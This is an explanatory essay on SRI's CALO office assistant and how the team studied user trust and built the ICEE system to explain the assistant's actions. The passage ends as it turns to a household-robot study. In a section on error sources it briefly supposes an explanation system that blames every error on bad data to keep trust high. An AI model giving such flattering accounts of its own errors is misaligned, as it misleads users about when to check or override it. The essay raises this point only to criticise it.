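# Explaining a learning assistant's actions to earn user trust in the CALO project

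## CALO and the problem of trusting an assistant that learns

CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, was an experimental software assistant for office workers. SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, began building it in 2003 with a large group of universities and companies. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the work under its Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme. A user could give CALO office tasks such as finding a time for a meeting, keeping email in order, planning a trip or buying a laptop, and it would work through them, sometimes over days or weeks. It also learned the user's preferences and new ways of doing tasks.

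Anyone who delegates to an assistant that learns has to decide how much to rely on it, knowing that it may handle next month's purchase differently from this month's. Researchers at Stanford and SRI interviewed CALO's test users about trust and built ICEE (the Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment), a system that answered users' questions about what CALO was doing and why.

### The project

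In July 2003 DARPA (2003) announced $22 million for the first phase of SRI's contract and $7 million for a sister project at Carnegie Mellon University. SRI's share covered 20 subcontractors, including Boeing's research arm, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. PAL then stood for "Perceptive Assistant that Learns" and CALO for "Cognitive Agent that Learns and Observes". CALO also alluded to the Latin *calonis*, which the agency translated as "soldier's assistant". According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, a short history of the project, the work ran for five years on $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI later drew on it to create Siri, which became a separate company in 2007. Apple bought the company in 2010.

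The soldier in CALO's name reflects the programme's military purpose. DARPA's programme page, *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, describes command centres in which hundreds of staff support a handful of decision-makers, and suggests they could be much smaller. The page also lists the abilities DARPA wanted in the new systems, including reasoning, learning from experience and explaining what they are doing. DARPA also expected the researchers to use the software themselves during development, partly to check that it met the needs of privacy, security and trust.

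To the user, much of CALO looked like a to-do list. Conley and Carpenter (2006), in *Towel*, describe an interface in which a person typed a reminder and the program offered matching tasks that it could run. The user could hand over a task with one click. Each delegated task had its own chat window, where CALO asked for missing details and reported results. Every active message in the chat had two standard buttons, "what are you doing right now?" and "why?". Conley and Carpenter hoped that these would improve users' trust by letting them look into the agent's actions. The 2006 version could change real calendars and send real email, but it only simulated purchases and conference registrations.

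### How a BDI agent works

CALO's central component was a BDI agent, a program organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. The terms come from the philosophy of action, particularly Michael Bratman's argument that intentions play a part in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot play alone. In the software, they name three stores of data. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, define beliefs as the system's information about its surroundings, which may be wrong, and desires as its objectives, which may conflict with one another. Intentions are the courses of action it has currently chosen.

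Rao and Georgeff argue that a program needs the third store because the world keeps changing while the program works out the best action from its beliefs and desires. A program that reconsiders after every change may spend its time reconsidering, while one that never reconsiders will carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense. Storing a commitment, along with a rule for dropping it, allows a middle course. Their example is an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport. Once its scheduling component has chosen a landing sequence, it keeps to that sequence until all the aircraft have landed or the next one can no longer make its slot, so a shift in the wind alone does not trigger a new calculation.

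The agent has a library of procedures, which are stored recipes for tasks. (Rao and Georgeff call them plans.) Each procedure has a trigger, which is the kind of event or goal it responds to, and a precondition that must hold before it can start. Its body lists actions and subgoals, and a subgoal may call another procedure. The agent runs in a loop. It reads new events, finds the procedures that could respond to them, and adds some of those to its intentions. It then carries out the next action due, takes in any events that have happened meanwhile, and drops the intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

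*Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, by McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, uses buying a laptop as its running example. The user supplies a specification, and the agent adopts a procedure with three subtasks. GetQuotes requires three quotes from three different sources, GetApproval requires a signature on a particular form from someone in the approving organisation, and SendOrderToPurchasing sends a requisition form to the purchasing department. The ending condition of one subtask is typically the starting condition of the next, so GetApproval cannot begin until the third quote arrives. If a user finds that nothing has happened for two days, there may be a fault, or the agent may be correctly waiting for a vendor to reply.

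While GetApproval is running, the agent's intentions form a stack, with the subtask on top of the larger task that gave rise to it. This makes the agent easier to explain, because its data already contain the reason for requesting a signature, which is a step in buying the laptop the user asked for. Rao and Georgeff gave communication with humans as one reason for keeping beliefs, desires and intentions in separate, identifiable structures. A conventional program that did the same office work might store none of this in a form that another program could read.

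CALO's task manager, which carried out tasks, ran on SPARK (the SRI Procedural Agent Realization Kit), SRI's framework for building BDI agents. In *The SPARK Agent Framework*, Morley and Myers (2004) gave SPARK's language a precise formal meaning so that other software could check procedures, repair them and even write new ones. They also built in introspection, which let the agent inspect its own state. Both features mattered later in CALO, whose task manager had a library containing procedures written by people and others that CALO had learned in part or in full.

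### What learning does to trust

CALO learned in several ways at once. Its scheduling component inferred a user's preferences from the meeting times they accepted or turned down. Another component took short typed instructions, such as to prepay a conference fee by credit card when the fee was under $500. It searched for a way to edit the relevant procedure and asked the user to confirm the change. CALO could then use the edited procedure immediately.

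CALO's learning complicates the usual way people come to trust a tool. As McGuinness and colleagues observe, trust in a system generally takes a series of good experiences over a long period. Ten successful purchases are evidence about the eleventh only if CALO will use the same procedure again. If it has revised the procedure in between, the record partly reflects one it no longer uses. The revision may well be an improvement, and the user may even have asked for it, but the user may not be able to tell an improvement from a new mistake until something goes wrong. Learning also tends to go worst at the beginning. In informal studies of the scheduling component, users showed little tolerance for bad suggestions, which were most likely in early use, when the component had few examples to learn from. Its developers eventually added a step in which users stated their preferences before the learning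 began.

A second difficulty is that CALO had many parts, and a single result could depend on all of them. It combined task execution with logical deduction and several kinds of learning, and it drew on both hand-built and software-generated sources of knowledge. Suppose that CALO sends off a laptop order with one approval when company policy requires two. The data may be wrong, with a recorded price too low to trigger the rule for expensive items. The procedure may be wrong because CALO learned the wrong threshold from an ambiguous instruction. Or the price and procedure may both be correct, but a reasoning component wrongly concluded that two signatures from one office counted as two approvals. The user sees the same order in every case, but each error needs a different fix. A single wrong price also gives the user little reason to doubt the next purchase, while a wrong threshold will make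 CALO mishandle every purchase above a certain sum until someone corrects it.

A user who cannot tell these cases apart has only crude options, such as checking everything the assistant does or no longer giving it tasks. Either would remove most of the benefit of having an assistant.

### What trust means here

The CALO researchers took their definition of trust from *An Ontology of Trust* (Huang and Fox, 2006), which is about how people can judge information and services from strangers on the web. Huang and Fox describe trust as a psychological state with three parts: the person expects the other party to behave in a particular way in a particular context, believes that this expectation is true, and is willing to be vulnerable by taking a risk based on that belief.

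The third part does a good deal of the work. Someone can be fairly sure that CALO will order the right laptop and still refuse to let it, and on this definition that person does not trust CALO with the order. Huang and Fox express the choice as a comparison of expected utilities. Let *p* be the probability that the other party behaves as expected, *G* the value to the user if it does, *L* the value if it does not, and *D* the value of the user's best alternative, such as doing the job by hand. Trusting pays when

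*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *L* > *D*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*D* − *L*) / (*G* − *L*).

The threshold depends on the task, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the value of doing the job by hand is zero. If a correct laptop order saves an hour and a botched one takes four hours to undo, the threshold is 4/5, and the user should delegate only if CALO gets such orders right more than 80 per cent of the time. If a correctly scheduled meeting saves a quarter of an hour and a wrongly scheduled one wastes a quarter of an hour, the threshold falls to one half. An assistant equally reliable at both jobs could therefore deserve trust with scheduling but not with purchasing. The formula also assumes that the user has some estimate of *p*, which is hard to get when the program keeps changing.

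Huang and Fox distinguish trust in what someone does, such as a florist delivering a bouquet as ordered, from trust in what someone believes, such as a wine expert's opinion of a bottle. CALO needed both kinds because it carried out tasks and presented conclusions for the user to act on. Huang and Fox prove that trust in belief can pass along a chain. For example, if a shop trusts its partner's judgement of porcelain, and the partner trusts a supplier's, the shop can trust the supplier's too, within the contexts that both links cover. CALO was itself a link in the user's chain, so to rely on a vendor's price, the user had to trust both the vendor and CALO's reading of the price.

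Trust in this sense is a state of mind, whereas reliance is what the user does, such as handing over a task or accepting the result without checking it. The two often go together, but a user short of time may rely on an assistant while doubting it, and another may trust it but have nothing to delegate. Trust also does not automatically follow the evidence. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, describes trust as forming through analogy and feeling as well as analysis. The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means depending on the assistant when it is right and checking or overriding it when it is wrong. More trust is not good in itself, because an explanation that reassured users whether or not CALO had made a mistake would raise trust but make reliance less appropriate.

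### Explanation before CALO

Explanation was already an old subject in artificial intelligence. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied a specialist's rules to a case, and they could explain a conclusion by replaying the rules that had led to it. MYCIN, which supported medical diagnosis, is the standard example. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020), a history that McGuinness co-wrote, says that such replays explained why and how a system reached a conclusion but typically ignored the situation of the person asking.

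Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, made the more basic complaint that a trace can show what a program did without showing why that was reasonable. Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could translate its own code into English. When asked how it dealt with calcium, it would report that if the level in the blood was above 10, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons. This was accurate, and the translation could not stop matching the code, as explanations written in advance can. But it left out the medical reason for the rule. High calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its rhythm, and the two together can be dangerous. The programmers knew this when they chose the rule, but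 the program could apply the rule without it, so they did not have to include it. The omission mattered to users. In informal trials in 1979, a user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout had to explain in person that surgery was coming up and can increase sensitivity to the drug.

Swartout's remedy, a system called XPLAIN, had an automatic programmer write the advisor from stated medical facts and principles and record how each general goal had turned into particular lines of code, so the software could look up the justification. CALO could not simply use this method, because nobody had derived its procedures from one set of principles. Some came from SRI's engineers and some from a user's passing instruction, and the only justification for a learned step might be that the user had asked for it on a certain date. CALO also acted over time, whereas most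 earlier work on explanation, as McGuinness and colleagues point out, dealt with inference and had generally left aside the conditions under which a task ends. Someone waiting for a laptop has reason to ask why CALO is still working on the request, unlike a doctor reading a finished recommendation.

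## Finding out why users distrust the assistant

Developers may misjudge why people distrust their assistant because they know how it works and most users do not. For *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) interviewed 14 people who had tried CALO and sorted their answers into eight themes. They did this because there was little research on what makes people trust an adaptive agent, a program that acts for its user and changes with experience. They concluded that explanation could address most of the concerns about trust that the users raised.

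### How the researchers ran the study

All 14 participants worked for SRI, the institute that led the project, and several of them were CALO developers. Ten used the assistant for about two weeks and four for about a day. Each of the ten did a variety of tasks with their own copy of CALO. McGuinness and colleagues, who reported on these ten in 2007, describe a wide range of ages, backgrounds and previous experience with the system, from an active developer who knew the algorithms to someone who had known nothing about the project.

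The length of use matters because CALO was supposed to improve with use. Someone who tries it for a day sees little of its learning and may not see a slow task finish, such as a laptop order that is waiting for quotes from three vendors. The four one-day participants could report on their first impressions and on how clear the interface was, but they had less evidence about whether CALO improved.

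After the trial, each participant had a scripted interview of 40 questions about failure, surprise, confusion, question-answering and trust. Eleven questions asked for a rating and 29 were open. Asking about failures and surprises is sensible because a question like "what did it do that you did not expect?" brings out a particular episode that the interviewer can follow up, while "do you trust it?" may bring out only an attitude. The fixed script let the researchers compare participants' answers, and the open questions let participants raise complaints that nobody had anticipated. If everyone answered every question, the researchers had 154 ratings and 406 open answers.

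McGuinness and colleagues used the interviews to identify the factors that users believe influence their trust, and the kinds of question users would like to ask an assistant in order to understand its answers. These beliefs are limited evidence of what actually influences trust, because people may be mistaken about the causes of their own attitudes. Participants also knew in advance that they would be interviewed about trust and understanding. This probably made them more observant, but it may also have prompted them to ask for understanding.

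The researchers then grouped answers from across the interviews by topic, which gave them the eight themes. Two are about which questions users wanted to ask and how much detail they wanted in the explanations. The other six are complaints or conditions: poor usability, feeling ignored, hidden reasoning, unknown sources, mismatched expectations, and how much CALO should do without a check.

Grouping complaints into themes depends on the analyst. A complaint that CALO recommended an odd vendor for no evident reason could go under hidden reasoning or unknown sources, and a different team might have ended up with six themes or ten. The 2007 write-up singled out only two factors, transparency and provenance. The eight themes are best read as a checklist of things that can go wrong between a user and a learning assistant, rather than as separate causes of equal weight.

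### Faults in the prototype and feedback that seemed to vanish

CALO was a research prototype, and many of the participants' problems were ordinary usability faults. These faults matter in a study of trust because users cannot easily tell them from faults in the assistant's reasoning. If a request produces no visible result, the window may have failed to update, CALO may have misinterpreted the request, or it may be waiting for someone's reply. A user who runs into this several times has a reason to distrust the assistant, even if its reasoning was sound every time.

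In *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, Yorke-Smith (2018), one of CALO's researchers, looks back on the testing of PTIME, the component that arranged meetings. The account helps to explain why the faults were there. When the project began, the researchers did not realise how robust and usable the software would have to be before anyone could evaluate it properly. Their experiments measured whether learning improved performance, in a controlled setting meant to simulate a period of real use. Yorke-Smith reports that, in retrospect, CALO's evaluation gave too little attention to whether the technology was useful and usable.

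The feeling of being ignored is more specific to software that learns. Participants gave CALO feedback, saw no sign that it had made a difference, and felt ignored. Users don't have this complaint about conventional programs because they don't expect them to learn from feedback.

PTIME's design shows how the impression could arise even when the learning was working. In response to a request, it typically displayed ten candidate schedules, then updated its model of the user's preferences from the one chosen and the nine passed over. By design, the list mixed the schedules PTIME rated highest with others included for variety. A user who picks a morning slot three times running will therefore probably still see some afternoons in the fourth list, and could conclude that the earlier choices counted for nothing. The list looks much the same whether the model has changed a good deal or not at all.

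This complaint could also reinforce itself. PTIME learned from people's choices among its suggestions, so users who see no point in choosing carefully will give it worse evidence, and its suggestions will improve more slowly. Participants do not appear to have described this loop, but it is a reason to treat the feeling of being ignored as a problem for PTIME's learning as well as a matter of manners.

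### Hidden reasoning

When the interviewers asked what would build trust, participants most often said transparency, meaning that the user can see what the assistant is doing and how it reached a result. Glass and colleagues report that 71 per cent of participants named it first.

According to the 2007 write-up, users mistrusted CALO's results when the reasoning behind them was not apparent. They were wary even of results that looked reasonable, and tried to verify them. They feared that a result might be "anecdotal or based on inappropriate information", as McGuinness and colleagues put it. An anecdotal result would be one that CALO had drawn from a case or two, for example by recommending a vendor because the user once bought a cable there. A recommendation can look plausible even when its basis is bad.

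Most users reacted this way whatever their technical background or familiarity with CALO, and even people close to the project found the assistant opaque. Someone can know how an algorithm works in general without knowing which data it used on a particular occasion or which version of a procedure it followed. A developer's knowledge also goes out of date when the program edits its own procedures. If the finding holds up, training users in how the assistant works would not replace showing them what it did in a particular case.

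The percentage itself deserves caution. Seventy-one per cent of 14 is ten people. Suppose for a moment that the participants were a random sample of everyone who might use such an assistant, and let *p* be the share of that larger group who would name transparency first. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs between two values of *p*. At the lower one, a sample of 14 would contain ten or more such people only 2.5 per cent of the time:

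P(*X* ≥ 10) = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.42.

At the upper one, it would contain ten or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time:

P(*X* ≤ 10) = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.92.

So the true share of users who would put transparency first could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to about 92 per cent, and the interviews do not establish that it is a majority. If the share were exactly half, a sample of 14 would still include ten or more such users about 9 per cent of the time. Estimating the share to within ten percentage points either way would take about 80 participants.

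On the other hand, transparency is clearly not a minor concern. The question was open, so participants could have named anything, including speed, accuracy or a better interface. If only a quarter of users would name transparency first, ten out of 14 would do so in about one sample in 3,000. The finding also does not rest wholly on the four one-day users. Even if all four gave this answer, so did six of the ten people with two weeks' experience.

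### Unknown sources and the cost of one error

Many users said they could not judge CALO's results because they did not know what information the results came from. They wanted provenance, a record of the sources, and told McGuinness and colleagues that with it they could trust results with little or no further checking.

Perhaps the most useful finding in the study is that, without such a record, users tended to blame CALO's wrong answers on a deep flaw in its reasoning. A single error could therefore greatly damage their trust. Errors that they could trace to faulty data damaged it much less.

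Both reactions make sense as inferences about what the assistant will do next time. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that a new user thinks there is a one-in-five chance that CALO's reasoning is seriously flawed. Bad data will spoil 5 per cent of its answers whether or not the reasoning is sound, and flawed reasoning, if it exists, will spoil a further 35 per cent. The user's estimate that the next answer will be right is then

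0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.88.

Now CALO gets something wrong, and the user cannot tell why. Flawed reasoning would produce errors 40 per cent of the time and sound reasoning only 5 per cent of the time, so the error points towards a flaw. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the reasoning is flawed becomes

(0.2 × 0.40) / (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 2/3,

and the estimate for the next answer falls to about 0.72. If the user instead learns that the cause was a wrong price in a vendor's list, the error says nothing about the reasoning, because bad data were equally likely either way. The estimate stays at 0.88. In the earlier example of a laptop order, delegation was worthwhile only above 80 per cent reliability. On these numbers, one unexplained error is enough to make the user stop delegating, while the same error with its source attached is not.

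If the user learns instead that the error came from a flaw in the assistant's reasoning, the estimate should drop to 0.60, lower than if they had learned nothing. An accurate record of causes should therefore sometimes lower trust. Provenance helps the user distinguish flawed reasoning from bad data. An explanation system that attributed every error to the data would keep trust high even when the reasoning was at fault.

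Data errors can also be harmful. If CALO keeps taking prices from a list that nobody updates, the next purchase is at risk too, and a user who forgives each error separately will miss the pattern. Many participants thought they would hardly need to check a result once they knew its source. This is worrying because even if the vendor is reliable, CALO may have copied the price of a different model. Knowing the source lets users check a result quickly, but they still need to check it.

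### What users expected it to do

Users also trusted CALO less when its abilities did not match their expectations. Trust in Huang and Fox's sense rests on an expectation, so a user with the wrong expectation can lose trust in software that is working as its designers intended.

It is hard to set users' expectations of a learning assistant. The word "learning" suggests that one correction should be enough, as it might be with a human secretary, and users have no obvious way to find out which other tasks a correction applies to. Someone who tells CALO to prepay a conference fee by card may expect it to pay a journal's publication fee the same way. If CALO applies the instruction only to conferences, it may be right to be cautious, but to the user it looks like a failure to learn.

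The trial was also short for this purpose, since two weeks covered only the early period, when PTIME had the least information to work with. Participants with different backgrounds would also have started with different expectations. A developer who knew that purchases were only partly implemented would not be surprised when one stalled, while a newcomer might take it as a sign that nothing worked. The interview script's questions about surprise are well suited to this problem because every surprise reveals an expectation that the user may never have put into words.

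### How much they would let it do

Participants were cautious about letting CALO act alone. They trusted it between 25 and 60 per cent of the time, and even then they wanted to be able to check what it had done and override it. They were particularly reluctant to let it make purchases.

If the participants used the 2006 version, which simulated purchases, or one like it, then in expressing reluctance they were predicting what they would do with real money at stake, not reporting what they had done. The prediction is plausible, though, because a mistaken purchase does more harm than a badly timed meeting and is harder to reverse.

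The condition about checking makes more of a difference than it might seem to, and a small extension of the earlier formula for trust brings this out. *G* and *L* are again the values of a correct and a wrong result, *D* that of doing the job by hand, and *p* the chance of a correct result. Now suppose that the user can check the result before it takes effect, at a cost *c*, and does the job by hand if it is wrong. Delegating with a check is worth

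*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *D* − *c*,

which beats doing the job by hand whenever

*p* > *c* / (*G* − *D*).

*L* drops out because the check catches the error before it does any harm. In the invented laptop example, where a correct order saves one hour and a botched one loses four, a ten-minute check lowers the threshold from 80 per cent to about 17 per cent. The participants' whole range lies above that threshold. An assistant that is right 60 per cent of the time saves an average of 26 minutes per order with checking and loses an hour without it. With checking, an assistant that is right only 25 per cent of the time still saves an average of five minutes per order.

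| How often CALO is right | Average result with a ten-minute check | Average result with no check |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | saves 5 minutes | loses 2 hours 45 minutes |
| 60% | saves 26 minutes | loses 1 hour |
| 96% | saves about 48 minutes | saves 48 minutes |

Checking stops being worthwhile at roughly the last row. The user should skip checking only when the expected damage from errors is smaller than the effort of checking, which here means when reliability is above about 96 per cent.

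This calculation treats the participants' percentages as estimates of how often CALO would be right, though they may have meant something looser. It also assumes that a check catches every error. But it suggests that what the participants asked for was reasonable, and that explanations can help by making *c* smaller. If an explanation cuts the check from ten minutes to two, delegation is worthwhile at even lower reliability, and checking remains worthwhile until the assistant is right more than 99 per cent of the time. Good explanations should therefore lead to more checks, each of them quicker, whereas many participants predicted that they would check less once they knew the sources.

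The participants wanted to be able to override CALO's actions as well as check them. An override requires a control in the software, and it has to work in time. If CALO has ordered the wrong laptop, even an excellent explanation only helps the user discover the mistake and doesn't reverse the order.

### The argument for explanation

Glass and colleagues use a table to match the eight themes with possible remedies. They judge that explanation would address five of the themes and part of two more, and on this basis they claim that it can deal with most of users' concerns.

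The claim is plausible for some of the complaints and rather strained for others. Taking the six themes described above one at a time, an explanation could contribute the following, and would leave the following undone:

| Complaint or condition | What an explanation could supply | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Usability faults | A clearer account of what has stalled | Repairing the interface |
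| Being ignored | Confirmation of what changed after feedback | Making the learning use the feedback |
| Hidden reasoning | The goal and conditions behind an action | Correcting reasoning that is wrong |
| Unknown sources | The origin of each piece of information | Replacing a bad source |
| Mismatched expectations | The limits of a procedure, and why it stopped | Adding abilities the assistant lacks |
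| Acting without a check | Evidence to check a result against | A way to stop or undo the action |

Explanations best address complaints about hidden reasoning and unknown sources, since in both cases users lack information. They are less suited to the feeling of being ignored. If CALO had not used someone's feedback, an honest explanation would confirm the suspicion. That might still help, because the user could stop wasting effort or report the fault, but it would be unlikely to make them trust the assistant more.

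Counting themes also overstates how much explanation helps. Two of the eight themes are about explanations themselves, partly because the script included a question about what people would like to ask an assistant. If both are among the five that explanation fully addresses, as they probably are, then it fully addresses only three of the other six. A count also gives every theme the same weight, but usability faults, which are one theme of the eight, could have caused most of the bad experiences.

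The order of events gives another reason for care. *Trustable Task Processing Systems* (Glass, McGuinness and colleagues, 2008) says the results of the trust study motivated the explanation system. Yet the team had written a plan for explaining CALO's tasks in 2005, and had a first version of ICEE by the time of the preliminary write-up in 2007. According to McGuinness and colleagues, the team began with a list of the kinds of explanation an assistant might need. The early interview results further supported the list, helped the team refine it, and helped them decide which kinds to build first. This was not improper, but people who are already building an explanation system are likely to ask about explanation, and to see a need for it in answers that another team might have blamed on poor interface design.

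The most serious limit is that participants said what they would want, but nobody compared their trust with and without the explanations. People often ask for features that they later ignore, and asking for transparency takes no effort. Counting how often people pressed the "why?" button in CALO's chat windows would have usefully supplemented the interviews by showing whether people who called explanations essential actually used them.

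Glass and colleagues can answer this kind of objection by distinguishing a study that guides a design from an evaluation of a finished one. A design study comes early and looks for problems worth solving, so it would be unreasonable to demand that it measure the effect of an unfinished solution.

The reply justifies using the interviews to decide what to build, but not treating them as evidence that the result will work. The project's papers are not always careful about this distinction. The 2007 write-up introduces the interviews as a way to evaluate "the use and effect of explanation", and concludes that the evaluation has demonstrated a link between understanding answers and establishing trust. The interviews showed only that users believed in such a link. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations change trust, and whether they change it in the right cases. Other researchers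 later ran such experiments.

The interviews also don't show how explanation compares with other uses of the same effort, because participants who named transparency first were not choosing between projects to fund. An undo button, a faster interface or a more accurate scheduling component might each have increased trust more than ICEE did.

### What fourteen SRI employees can tell a designer

The confidence interval for the 71 per cent figure assumed random sampling, but the sample was not random. Everyone in it worked for the institute that was building CALO. This could have biased the answers in either direction. Employees might judge a colleague's work leniently, or excuse faults because they know how hard the problem is. Developers also know where the weak points are and may be more suspicious than outsiders. There was no outside group for comparison, so the size and direction of the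 bias are unknown, and a wider margin of error would not correct it.

The participants also had little to lose, and trust, as the project used the term, involves taking a risk. An SRI employee who tried a prototype for two weeks, with simulated purchases and the developers nearby, ran much smaller risks than an office manager who depended on CALO for a department's orders. The participants could describe what they thought of the assistant, but they had fewer chances to find out how much they would risk by relying on it.

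The prototype's faults also limit the conclusions. Glass and colleagues offer their findings as guidelines for adaptive agents in general, but participants had used only one agent at one stage of its development. Better engineering would presumably have removed some of the distrust. Yorke-Smith concludes from PTIME that judging a component by an evaluation of the whole system can mislead, as can judging the whole system by an evaluation of one component. Someone who trusted CALO only a quarter of the time might have been reacting to a poor scheduling component, a failed email search or many small annoyances combined. Users' wish to know sources and to check before money is spent seems more likely to persist with better agents, because it doesn't depend on the prototype's faults.

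Small samples are nonetheless much better at finding problems than at measuring them. If one user in five has a particular concern and would mention it when asked, the chance that at least one of 14 randomly chosen people will raise it is

1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96.

A concern that only one user in 20 has stands about an even chance of coming up in 14 interviews. The interviews should therefore reveal most of the common reasons for distrust among people like those interviewed, but they are too few to rank those reasons with any confidence. They also can't reveal concerns that SRI's staff did not share. Fear that the employer will read the assistant's records, for instance, might be common in another office and absent from a research institute.

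Recruiting outsiders would have been the obvious improvement, but it would have taken considerable work. Yorke-Smith points out that testing software in people's real working lives requires significant extra development, because the software has to be robust enough for them to rely on, and that the test's success depends on how easily they can adopt it. The team still had to decide what its explanation system should do, so interviewing colleagues was a reasonable place to start.

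## Choosing the questions the assistant must answer

A team building an explanation system has to decide early which questions it will answer, because different questions need different data. To say when a laptop order will be finished, CALO needs the starting time of each step and a rough estimate of how long the rest will take. To say where a price came from, it must have recorded the source when the price arrived. However, *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) found that the capabilities of AI systems, rather than users' demands, had mostly determined which explanations people got.

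In their interviews, Glass and colleagues asked the 14 CALO test users what questions they would like to ask the assistant, then had them rate nine prepared types of question on a five-point scale.

### Naming questions and rating them

It was sensible to ask participants for their own questions before showing them the list, since people who have just read nine types of question tend to repeat them. The list was still useful because people recognise a good question more easily than they think of one, and it let all the participants give their opinions on the same items.

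The nine types came from a taxonomy of the doubts people have while using software, which Silveira and colleagues had drawn up for designers of online help. It includes procedural questions ("How do I do this?"), requests for guidance ("What should I do now?"), and questions about navigation ("Where am I?"). Five of the nine types averaged 3.0 or more.

That cut-off is imprecise. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of an average over 14 people would be 1/√14 ≈ 0.27, and a 95 per cent confidence interval would extend almost 0.6 points either way. A question type that averaged 2.8 could easily be as popular among users in general as one that averaged 3.2. An average of 3.0 can also mean either that everyone found a question mildly useful or that half the participants thought it essential and the other half had no use for it. In the second case, a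 designer should probably support the question.

Participants named 34 questions of their own, and four questions made up 16 of them:

- What are you doing now?
- Why did you do that?
- When will you finish?
- What sources did you use?

These four questions were an obvious place to start because they accounted for nearly half of participants' requests. Each remaining question was less common, so supporting it would satisfy fewer requests.

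### Why a manual cannot answer them

All four questions are context-sensitive, meaning that the answers depend on what the assistant is doing when the user asks. Users could learn from a CALO manual that GetApproval follows GetQuotes, but not that two quotes have arrived and the third vendor has yet to reply. "Why did you do that?" is even harder to answer from a manual when the assistant learns, because the user may have taught it the relevant step after the manual was written.

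Users of other software ask questions that fixed documentation can answer well. In *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model*, Goel, Sikka and colleagues describe AskJill, which answers questions about Skillsync, a service that matches companies' training needs with college courses. They drew 52 questions from focus groups of likely users, many of whom wanted to know how to complete a task, such as adding a competency to a request. AskJill answers from a glossary of 41 terms and a model of ten tasks, which are the same for every user. In a trial, seven users asked it 219 questions and it answered 200 correctly. But a glossary and a general task model would not explain why a company's own request had stalled, which is the kind of thing CALO's users wanted to know.

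The question "What sources did you use?" also fell outside Silveira and colleagues' taxonomy. The taxonomy suits users of conventional programs, which mostly work on material the users have supplied. These users need to know what to do next, and seldom have to ask where the program's information came from. CALO drew conclusions from prices and messages it collected from elsewhere, so its users also had to decide whether to believe it.

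### Offering questions to people who would not ask

Participants told the interviewers that they would not have thought to ask a computer such questions. This is understandable, since most software of the time could not have answered them. Users who do not know that the assistant can explain its actions will leave an empty text box blank, so the assistant has to offer the questions itself.

CALO's chat windows already had two standard buttons, for "what are you doing right now?" and "why?". ICEE added follow-up questions that depended on the context. When a user asked why CALO was working on a subtask, ICEE could answer that it was one step in a larger task, and then suggest asking why the subtask was unfinished, when it would finish, or what sources CALO had used. According to McGuinness and colleagues, a follow-up might ask for more detail, clarify something in the explanation, or in effect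 request a different kind of answer to the original question. Ready-made questions also reached ICEE in a structured form, so it did not have to interpret free text.

The drawback is that a menu steers people toward the questions it lists. If ICEE never offers "can you still cancel this?", the designers may not learn that users wanted to ask it. Click counts will also partly reflect which questions the menu displays. Letting users type as well would reveal some of the missing questions. AskJill accepts typed questions and suggests topics it covers when it has no answer. In the trial, ten of its 19 failures were questions outside its competence, including one about the weather.

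### How much detail to give

The level of detail was another theme in the interviews. Users got too little information from CALO's message "Not Okay" and too much from its constant status messages.

The two complaints are compatible. A user who reads "Not Okay" during a laptop purchase needs to know which step has failed and whether to do anything about it. But if the assistant sends a message at every step, the user must read them all to find the one that matters, and will probably stop reading. Making every message a medium length would not solve this, because the same person may want one line about a purchase that is going well and a full account of one that has gone wrong.

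Follow-up questions help because the assistant can give a short answer first and let the user ask for more. In the laptop example, "I am trying to buy a laptop, and getting approval is one subgoal" may be enough. If it is not, the user can ask what is holding up the approval. This works when users request explanations, but the assistant must still decide when to interrupt them with one they didn't request. ICEE could do little to predict what a particular person would want, because its user model contained only stated preferences. McGuinness and colleagues suggested that future work might let people switch between a summary of the agent's whole plan and a detailed account of a single action.

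### Sorting the questions by task

McGuinness, Glass and colleagues (2007), in *A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems*, point out that there had been little earlier work on listing the questions an explanation system should answer. They proposed categories for systems that carry out tasks, and for each category they gave alternative strategies for choosing an answer. With the laptop purchase as the example, the categories cover questions like these:

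| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why are you getting approval? |
| Status | What is happening with the quotes? |
| History | Which vendors have you already contacted? |
| Plans | What will you do once the manager has signed? |
| Ordering | Why do you need the quotes before the approval? |
| Time | When will you finish getting quotes? |
| Provenance | Who asked for this purchase, and where did you get the procedure? |

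These question types concern what the assistant is doing, while Silveira and colleagues' types mostly concern what the user is doing or should do. The list covers the four questions participants named most often: "what are you doing now?" (status), "why did you do that?" (motivation), "when will you finish?" (time) and "what sources did you use?" (provenance). This fit is partly to be expected, because the team used the early interviews to refine its list.

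Provenance covers the origins of the task and the procedure as well as the data. This matters for an assistant that learns. If CALO asks for one signature where company policy requires two, the user needs to know whether an engineer wrote that step or CALO learned it from an instruction, which a list of price sources would not show.

The categories overlap in practice. Someone who asks "why haven't you finished?" might want the status of the current step, the order of the steps, or a date. A category narrows the relevant facts, but the system still has to choose among them.

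### What people would ask a household robot

The CALO team had 34 questions named by users, all of them SRI employees. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger set of 1,893 questions for household robots, gathered from 100 people recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Only four of these people had ever programmed a robot.

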